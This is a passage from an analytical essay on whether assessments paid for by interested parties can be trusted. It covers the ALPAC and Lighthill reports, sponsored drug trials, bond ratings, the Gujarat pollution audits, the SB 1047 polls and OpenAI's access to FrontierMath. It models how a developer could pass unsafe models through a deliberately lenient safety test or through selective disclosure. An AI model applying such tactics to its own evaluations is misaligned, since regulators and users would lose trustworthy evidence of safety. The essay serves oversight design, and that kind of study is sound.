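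Hutchins thinks that Dostert's more important aim was to attract research funds to Georgetown, and that he succeeded. But the money took almost two and a half years to arrive. In the meantime, Soviet researchers who had seen reports of the demonstration built a similar prototype, and their interest seems to have prompted the American grant of June 1956. The National Science Foundation (NSF) officially made the grant, but the CIA, whose director was a good friend of Dostert's, supplied the funds. The demonstration may therefore have helped Georgetown mainly by attracting Soviet interest. The newly funded team studied the 1954 design for a few months and then abandoned it.

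### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA had funded machine translation research for about a decade and, according to Hutchins (2014), were increasingly concerned at the lack of progress. The NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences to form the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, which was outside the funded projects. Two of the other six members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee also heard from active researchers, including Paul Garvin, the linguist behind the 1954 demonstration.

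According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a detailed summary of the ALPAC committee's report, the committee recognised two possible grounds for public support of research. The research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or a solution to an operational need. The committee judged machine translation only on the second ground.

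ALPAC first asked whether the government needed more translation, and found that it didn't. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It also suggested that scientists who often needed Russian papers could learn to read them in 200 hours or less.

ALPAC then compared machines with people on speed, cost and quality. The fastest human service took 15 days for 50 pages. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division waited at least 65 days for documents it sent to outside contractors, but 109 days for those it put through its own machine system. The machine system took longer mainly because of the editing and production afterwards. An experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, a committee member, found that unedited machine output was mostly "decipherable", but slow to read and sometimes misleading or wrong.

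The cost comparison included readers' time, which ALPAC assumed would double with unedited machine output. In simplified form, suppose a human translation costs H, machine output costs M, and each reader spends time worth r on the human version. With n readers, the human translation costs H + nr in total and the machine output costs M + 2nr. The human translation is cheaper once n exceeds (H − M)/r, which ALPAC put at about 20 readers. Unedited machine output was cheaper for documents with fewer readers, provided they could tolerate the errors. ALPAC itself complained that some translated journals had very low circulations, so this result was less damning for machine translation than ALPAC's conclusions suggest.

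The committee was less careful elsewhere. In one study, eight translators found editing machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. The main text quoted at length a translator who thought editing saved no time. ALPAC also printed recent output from four systems and invited readers to compare it with the sentences from 1954, which read better. That comparison was invalid because the 1954 system only had to translate sentences its developers had chosen, while the later systems worked on unprepared text. Dostert's demonstration had made the field look too advanced in 1954, so the comparison ten years later made it look as though the field had gone backwards.

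ALPAC's often-repeated figure of $20 million in government spending was probably too high. Hutchins estimates that American machine translation research received $12 million to $13 million, and says the larger figure included computer equipment and work that had little to do with translation. He still agrees that the return was poor.

The nine recommendations included better ways of evaluating translations, faster human translation, and aids such as glossaries. None called for research on fully automatic translation. In a separate statement to the president of the Academy, Pierce urged the NSF to provide reasonably large-scale support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

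Hutchins objects that ALPAC considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, and ignored the demand for translation in commerce and industry. It was fair for ALPAC to ask for practical results, even if immediate usefulness is a poor test of a research field, because the agencies were funding research partly to get translations and Dostert had promised such results within a few years. ALPAC's chapter on linguistics also defended basic research, describing excellent research as having "value in itself" and as essential to later applications, but the nine recommendations left this argument out. ALPAC had good evidence that machine translation was of little use to government translators, but many readers concluded that the whole field had failed.

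### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main public funder of British university science. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill to review AI to help the council decide on funding requests, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council was also worried about costs and about quarrels among AI researchers at the University of Edinburgh, one of the country's largest AI centres.

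Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician, best known for his work on fluids, and did not claim to know AI. Lighthill (1972) said that what became known as the *Lighthill Report* would describe how the field appeared to "a lay person after two months" of reading. He claimed expenses for 39 days of work at £12.60 a day.

He sorted AI research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** practical applications, such as machines that read printed text or help to design parts.
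- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** models of the brain and of behaviour, for use in neurobiology and psychology.
- **B, the bridge between them, or "building robots":** work on general-purpose machines with abilities like a person's, which was supposed to connect A and C.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had produced useful results, though with disappointments, and that B had largely failed. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves a problem by searching through possible steps soon has too many sequences to search. With three options at each step, there are about 59,000 sequences of ten steps and 3.5 billion of twenty. Designers could avoid this by giving a program detailed knowledge of a narrow field, but the program then lost the generality that category B was supposed to provide. Lighthill praised one category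 B program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which used English to discuss a simulated world of blocks, but he cautioned against judging the whole category by one success.

The SRC published the survey with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with the conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, accepted much of the argument but thought Lighthill put too much weight on the brain's hardware and too little on its software. Donald Michie, also at Edinburgh and the leading advocate of the work Lighthill had attacked, was much more hostile. McCarthy, a prominent American AI researcher, wrote that if one took the three categories seriously, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". Many of them were studying intelligence for its own sake, which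 Lighthill had treated only as a bridge between other subjects.

Lighthill's categories were less of an outsider's invention than McCarthy implied. Michie had used very similar ones in an earlier report for the SRC, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a channel of communication between them. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, thinks Lighthill must have based his categories on Michie's, directly or indirectly. Michie and Lighthill disagreed about whether the middle category was worth funding.

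By a common account, the report led the British government to end support for AI research at most universities. Its effect on Edinburgh is more certain. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that the atmosphere his report created had allowed the university to reorganise its AI work and move Michie "to the sidelines", and that the field had flourished there as a result. Lighthill had an obvious interest in defending his report, but his claim was specific enough that others at the university could have contradicted it. In the same year Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a paper recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

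### Did the reports cause the cuts?

Under the four-part test, an assessment influenced policy if decision makers had it in time, cited it, changed their plans, and had no other equally good reason to act. Part of the decline in machine translation came before the ALPAC report, so the report can't explain it. Government-supported projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised, received no funding after 1963. Soon after the report, Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that "The bloom is now off the rose" and found only a small number of American projects left.

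For the cuts that followed, the answer to the test's first question is yes, but the answers to the others are less clear. Hutchins doesn't quote any agency citing ALPAC as its reason, or describe what the agencies would otherwise have spent. Disappointing results and the sponsors' own doubts could explain why they reduced funding, but they don't explain as well why substantial American funding didn't return for some twenty years. Hutchins recalls that for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation because it was "almost shameful". ALPAC may have had its largest effect on people who had no part in the original decision, and the test tends to miss that kind of slow conceptual influence.

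Hutchins first credits ALPAC with ending substantial funding, but later says that its impact can be exaggerated. The later statement fits the dates he gives better. ALPAC probably sped up a decline that had already begun and made it harder to reverse.

The SRC had Lighthill's survey in July 1972 and discussed it that September, early enough that it could have influenced the council's decisions. The SRC also published the survey, which makes its use of it unusually visible. But it is hard to say what the council would have done without it. Agar concludes from Lighthill's papers that the SRC gave a "preliminary steer" to an "apparently independent report". This makes it more likely that the council used the report to justify a decision it already favoured. It doesn't prove that the council had decided on cuts, since a funder can have doubts and still want to know whether they are right. The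 council also published Michie's hostile reply, which is a little odd if it only wanted support for a decision.

Agar also suggests that the report's conclusions reflected Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill may therefore have needed little steering from Flowers to be sceptical of category B, and the report would probably have been critical even if Flowers had said nothing. In that case, Flowers's choice of reviewer would have mattered more than any instructions he gave.

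The broader claim that Lighthill started a worldwide "AI winter" is weak. *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that the AI community grew steadily in the 1970s. Haigh notes that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. These figures are weak evidence about Britain, though, because the group could have grown even if one country cut its AI grants severely. A comparison of the SRC's AI grants each year with its spending plans from before September 1971, when Flowers wrote to Lighthill about the review, would be much better evidence of what the report changed.

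### What outsiders could and couldn't offer

Lighthill had no AI project to protect, so he had one less reason to exaggerate the field's prospects. Michie did have a project to protect, so his complaints that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty deserve somewhat less weight. But they had some basis, since Lighthill himself had said he was a layman with two months of reading. Lighthill also had a stake in the argument despite being outside AI, because he had spent years promoting a view of how research should relate to practice.

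ALPAC had more expertise, but its two former machine translation researchers had given up on the field and might have wanted their decision confirmed. Expertise also didn't prevent the bad comparison with 1954, though it did help the committee produce evidence that others could check. ALPAC published its editing study and funding figures in appendices, and Hutchins used them decades later to show where the main text was misleading. Lighthill named about 50 people in his report, but McCarthy noted that he didn't refer to any specific papers, so his critics had trouble tracing his judgment to particular results.

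The bodies that commissioned the two reviews both had a stake in the findings. The agencies behind ALPAC had funded machine translation for years and could have wanted either to defend that spending or to stop it. The SRC had to pay for any AI research it approved, and Flowers chose who would assess whether that research was worthwhile. An outside reviewer can be independent of the researchers and still depend on the funder for the appointment, the question and the terms of the review.

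## Does it matter who pays for an assessment?

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of who pays by comparing many assessments with different sponsors and by studying cases where the payer changed but little else did. The best evidence comes from drug trials, bond ratings and pollution audits.

### Drug and device studies

Drug and medical device companies pay for many of the studies that test their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for the medical research organization Cochrane, examines the evidence on whether this affects the findings. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

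| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies found in favour of the product 27 percent more often. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The review gives no estimate of how much larger the claimed benefits were, because the 19 papers with data on this reported it too differently to combine.

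The figure for harms is nearly useless because the interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign group, still told its readers that sponsored studies routinely show "less harms".

Reviewers usually judge a trial by a standard list of risks. They check, for example, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether many patients dropped out, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Sponsored studies did no worse on this list, and they did better at hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient got. Someone who relied on the list would therefore trust sponsored studies at least as much as the others, even though they favour the sponsor more often. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic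 biases".

A sponsor can affect the outcome without breaking any of the rules on the list. The review mentions the framing of questions and selective reporting. For instance, a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's in an otherwise flawless trial. The data fit selective reporting a little less well, because sponsored studies did not score worse on it. But the standard check looks for results missing from a published study, so it can't detect studies the company never published.

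Sponsored trials could also have more favourable results without any bias, because a company may pay for trials mainly when earlier work suggests that its product will succeed. The same selection problem makes cost overruns poor evidence of lying. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison like theirs can't establish cause. Selection doesn't explain the last row of the table, though, because a company that only tests good products has no obvious reason to publish conclusions that fit its own results less well. That row is probably the review's best evidence of bias, although it rests on six papers and the interval nearly reaches 1.

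More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has data on 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The first rate is only about 15 percent higher than the second, although the paper's odds ratio of 2.9 could be misread as a threefold difference. The high rates are probably not typical, because successful trials attract citations. Trials that made their full protocol available favoured the sponsor about as often as trials that didn't (90 percent against 84), so publishing the protocol is not an obvious remedy. This comparison is imprecise because only 50 trials had not made the protocol available.

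### Bond ratings

A bond rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A general change in the economy can't easily explain this rise, because it should have affected Moody's ratings as well.

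S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit, and so more to gain from a better rating. The researchers take this as a sign that the conflict of interest caused the rise.

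In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) accepts that the ratings rose but disagrees about why. He argues that an issuer with a contract tells the agency more about its business, including things investors don't know. With that information, the agency might raise a rating that had been too low. He found that the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the change, these agencies also became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default.

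S&P's decision to raise only some ratings could reflect either bias or better information. Weak borrowers have the most to gain from a lenient agency, but an agency may also learn the most from their private accounts. The link to higher fees fits bias better, because it is harder to see why private information should matter more when the fee is higher. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case making the agencies independent of issuers would have removed some bias and also some accuracy. AI evaluators could face a similar trade-off, because the developer that might pay them also controls how much of the model they can examine.

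### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The bond studies had no direct way to check what a rating should have been. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that did, because a factory's pollution can be measured again. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

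Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. The plant hired and paid an auditing firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and boiler emissions. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. They could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

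All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment, which covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
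- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants that had stayed under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect the check. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range in which a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

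Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the repeat readings met the standard, compared with almost 85 percent of the auditors' own readings. The 29-percentage-point gap is the rate of false compliance. Under the new rules, that rate fell by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms signing up for the new system.

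Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings that met the legal standard barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

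Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their water or electricity in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for plants just over the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to be punished. Better assessments might have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted.

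The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. Some parts probably work only together. If plants can still choose their auditor, for example, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even when someone else pays. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people repeating the readings might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

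In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. All four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network that has an interest in showing that its research gets used. But the regulator had helped design the experiment, which makes it easier to believe that the results influenced the change.

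### The polls on California's SB 1047

A sponsor can affect an assessment's results by choosing the question, even if it never tampers with the results. The opinion polls on SB 1047 are an unusually clear example. This 2024 California bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, polled Californians several times that summer. One of its questions described a law that would require safety tests and make developers who had not taken appropriate precautions liable if their models caused catastrophic harm. Support in its polls ranged from about 60 to 70 percent. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll in which 77 percent favoured requiring companies to test models for safety risks.

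The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and its poll found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Respondents heard no argument for the bill, and were told that it would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to follow bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave the state and take jobs with them.

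Both wordings were flawed, but the Chamber's was worse. The supporters' questions described the bill's purpose but left out its costs. The Chamber's question left out the purpose, and its warning about startups was misleading because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The polls also differed in their samples and dates, so the gap between 28 and 77 percent doesn't show the effect of wording alone. One pollster would have to give different wordings to random halves of the same sample to measure that effect.

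The AI Policy Institute also ran a poll after agreeing on the wording with a policy analyst who opposed the bill, and a majority still supported the bill. This is better evidence than any of the other polls, because a critic who accepted the question in advance can't easily blame the wording afterwards. The result also suggests that the supporters' polls were closer to the truth than the Chamber's, although few respondents probably had firm views on such a technical bill before the pollster described it.

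None of the polls decided the outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Paying for a test can also let the sponsor see the questions in advance. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved about 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent.

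On the same day, in a revision to its paper, Epoch disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. It said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems to check results independently. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

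When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed.

Access to the questions can be a problem even if a company keeps its promise not to train on them. It could still use them to choose between versions of a model, or to find the prompts and tools that work best on that kind of problem. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but a reader in December 2024 could not rule it out and did not know that OpenAI had access to the questions. The 1954 translation demonstration was weak evidence for a similar reason.

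Epoch has since described on its benchmark pages what OpenAI paid for and can see, and it keeps the solutions to about 50 problems private. Keeping solutions private is more useful than disclosure, which lets readers discount a score but leaves them guessing by how much. Epoch can compare a model's score on those 50 or so problems with its score on the rest, and a large difference would be a warning sign.

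### How far does this carry over to AI evaluation?

The Gujarat experiment shows that assessors can produce badly biased results when the party they assess picks and pays them, and that changing those arrangements can remove most of the bias. The drug and bond studies make it likely that the problem extends beyond Gujarat. These studies don't measure the effect in AI evaluation, and there are reasons it could be smaller or larger there than in Gujarat.

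Gujarat had dozens of little-known auditing firms competing on price. Only a few organizations evaluate frontier models, and each would lose a lot if people stopped believing it. Duflo and colleagues think reputation does more to keep auditors honest in concentrated markets like this one, but add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight. However, someone else can check a pollution reading within two weeks, while AI results can depend much more on the choice of method, as with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A biased evaluator could therefore reach a convenient answer by choosing a defensible method, without inventing data.

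Researchers can't yet make even a simple comparison of AI evaluations by funder, like the one for drug trials. Most clinical trial reports declare their funders, so researchers can sort them by sponsor. Most of the AI evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored left out how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and the only three that gave any of this information were developers' own papers.

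An experiment like the one in Gujarat would be feasible in principle. A fund could pay for some evaluations and developers for others. Evaluators would be assigned at random and given the same access, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Too few frontier models come out each year to randomise by model, but each goes through many separate tests, which could be randomised instead. The hardest part would probably be persuading developers to give the same access to evaluators they had not chosen.

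## When is there reason to believe an interested party?

Officials can't judge how far to believe a particular report just from knowing that sponsors tend to get favourable results. They can't ignore interested parties either, because a developer usually knows more about its AI model than anyone else. Economists have worked out how much a sensible audience can learn from someone whose motives it understands. Frechette (2017) sorts the standard economic models by whether the audience can verify what it hears and whether the sender has committed in advance to a way of reporting.

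### Silence as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can reveal or conceal each one but can't misreport it, because the buyer can check it or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom notes that the same kind of model could describe a firm and its regulator.

Suppose every AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and a regulator can verify any score a developer publishes. If only developers with at least 50 published, the regulator would assume the silent ones averaged 25. A developer with a score of 49 would then look better by publishing, and so would every other silent developer above 25. The average among those still silent would fall to 12.5, which would give more of them a reason to publish, and so on until only those with a score of 0 had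 nothing to gain. Economists call this "unraveling". As Harbaugh and To (2005) explain, even bad news is worth disclosing if the audience would otherwise assume something worse.

This argument requires the regulator to assume that anything a developer withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and to be able to tell when a developer is withholding something. Milgrom admits that his model takes the second requirement to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The developer does not have to be honest by nature or under a legal duty to disclose.

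The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a party can benefit from withholding bad results when the audience can't tell whether it has any results. Suppose that one developer in four never ran the safety test and can't prove it. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no score, though their models would average 50 if tested. Another 25 have scores below 33 and don't disclose them. The models of these 50 silent developers average about 33, so a developer that scored 20 looks better by saying nothing. More generally, if a share q of developers has no score, those with scores below 100 × √q / (1 + √q) stay silent. Even if only one developer in 100 has no score, those that scored below 9 still benefit from silence, although a regulator would most want to know about their models.

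Medicine has a partial remedy. Major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011, *Bayesian Persuasion*). Readers can then see that a trial took place, so they again have reason to be suspicious if its results are missing.

Some omissions in AI evaluation reports are already easy to detect. Somebody chose and paid for every evaluation that Staufer and colleagues scored, so readers could tell that most of the reports left out who it was. According to Milgrom's argument, readers should have assumed the worst about those arrangements, and the evaluators should have disclosed them to avoid this. Since most evaluators didn't, their readers were probably much less sceptical than the buyer in Milgrom's argument.

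Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if a developer picks 5 of 50 comparable test results for its announcement, a careful reader should assume that none of the other 45 is better than the weakest of the 5.

### Claims that nobody can check

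An audience can't verify everything an interested party tells it. For example, a developer might assure a minister that its engineers expect no trouble with the next model. Economists call this cheap talk, because the developer loses nothing by saying it and the minister can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still carry some information, but less as the two sides' interests diverge.

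A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version. In AI terms, suppose a regulator must decide how freely a developer may release a model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without restriction). Only the developer knows the level t that would be right for the public, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to choose t, but the developer wants a slightly higher level, t + b, and both know the bias b.

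If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, the developer would add b to the truth. Exact reports are therefore not credible, but vague ones can be. Suppose the developer reports only whether t is below or above a cutoff c. The regulator responds to "below" with the midpoint of the lower range, c/2, and to "above" with the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The developer will be truthful if it likes the two responses equally when t equals c. This requires its preferred level, c + b, to be halfway between them, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

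| Developer's bias b | Cutoff | Regulator's response to "below" | Regulator's response to "above" | How often the developer reports "above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 90% |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | no informative report |

With a bias of 0.2, the developer gives the reassuring report nine times in ten, so it hardly changes what the regulator does. The warning is rare but precise, since the developer gives it only when t is in the bottom tenth of the scale. With a bias of 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from the report. A smaller bias allows finer reports, and at 0.05 the developer can credibly distinguish three levels. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* in the laboratory and found that messages became less informative as preferences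 diverged.

Communication can fail even when the developer's and regulator's interests are close. If the regulator ignores everything the developer tells it, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, which justifies ignoring them. The model shows the most that the two sides could communicate, and they may well communicate less.

### A test designed to persuade

Kamenica and Gentzkow study an interested party who can't lie or hide results but can choose what to investigate. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor can get 60 percent of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing.

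The same method works for a developer that needs a regulator's approval. Suppose the regulator thinks a new model is safe with probability 0.6 and will approve it only if that probability reaches 0.9. With no test, it approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves 60 percent of models. The developer can do better with a test that every safe model passes and that one unsafe model in six also passes. For 30 models, the results would on average look like this:

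| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Unsafe models | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The regulator approves the 20 models that pass, or two in three. Of those 20, 18 are safe, which just meets the 90 percent it requires. The other two are unsafe, though nobody falsified or concealed a result. If unsafe models pass at rate x, a model that passes is safe with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x). This equals 0.9 when x is one sixth, so the developer makes the test exactly that lenient.

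The regulator does no better with this test than it would by approving nothing. Its 90 percent requirement implies that it considers one unsafe approval nine times as bad as one safe approval is good, so the harm from the 2 unsafe approvals cancels the benefit from the 18 safe ones. The developer has chosen the test so that it alone benefits.

A real developer could get a result like this without rigging a test. For instance, it could make only a modest effort to elicit a model's dangerous abilities. Every safe model would pass, but so would any unsafe model whose dangerous abilities appear only with greater effort. The pass would be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

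The regulator's approval standard affects how good a test it gets. If it approved at 0.75, the developer could use a test that half of unsafe models pass, and a quarter of approved models would then be unsafe. The regulator's interests would be closer to the developer's, but it would learn less. This is the reverse of the cheap-talk result, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in their model closer interests can make communication either better or worse. The regulator's initial opinion also matters. If it started out 80 percent confident and kept the 0.9 requirement, four in nine unsafe models could pass, so a developer with a good reputation can get approval with a weaker test.

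Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience sees the design of the test and that the sender can't suppress or distort the results afterwards. They think this is reasonable for registered drug trials, and they also cite the studies of smoking that tobacco companies commissioned from third parties. It is a strong assumption for AI evaluations, because a regulator would have to know that one unsafe model in six passes, and nobody has a large collection of models known to be unsafe to measure this on. If the regulator believed that the test passed one unsafe model in 20 when it actually passed one in three, it would be about 97 percent confident that a model that passed was safe, when it should be 82 percent confident.

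Researchers have found that industry-funded studies tend to favour their sponsors, but this doesn't prove that anybody was fooled. When an official can only approve or refuse, a slanted study can benefit its sponsor even if the official understands the slant. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach a different result in their example of lobbying, in which a politician can adjust a policy by small steps. There, the lobbyist's best choice is either a fully revealing study or no study at all. They suggest that if industries commission biased studies anyway, the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort the results, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example. The payoffs do differ when the official can only approve or refuse.

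The model also suggests that the regulator can defend itself inexpensively by running its own check on the AI models that pass. After a pass the regulator is exactly undecided, so even a little extra information is worth having. If its check of the 20 that passed caught one of the two unsafe ones, it would be clearly better off. It wouldn't need to check the 10 that failed, since every AI model that fails this test is unsafe.

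### How people actually weigh expert claims

In these models, the audience knows the sender's motives and adjusts for them correctly. Real audiences also judge trustworthiness by rougher signs, such as whether the sender gives numbers, sounds confident or discloses interests.

In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when others don't trust their judgement. A fixed method of calculation seems to leave less room for favouritism, so it can satisfy people who distrust whoever does the calculating. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, the agency behind the Mississippi lock study. In his account, the Corps developed strict rules for comparing costs and benefits because powerful opponents kept challenging its projects, while French state engineers were more secure in their position and could rely more on their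 own judgement.

Porter's account explains why a number can be persuasive without being right. The Corps's strict rules didn't stop officials from manipulating the data on the Mississippi locks. Outsiders at least have something to check when a number comes with its method and data. A number presented without them is persuasive mostly because people trust the numbers that do come with them.

An interested party's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the knowledge about accuracy were aware of its weaknesses. Those who supported the missile programmes but had not produced the knowledge themselves were the most certain. People who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber, were also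 highly doubtful. MacKenzie called the low level of doubt among the programmes' supporters the "certainty trough".

The people who brief ministers often belong to this middle group. They are close enough to the technology to sound authoritative but weren't present when the test went wrong, so it makes sense for officials to ask to speak to whoever ran the tests.

The certainty trough is a rough pattern from one field, though, and it doesn't always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build models can become attached to them and overlook faults that other scientists notice. Opponents' doubts can also be wrong.

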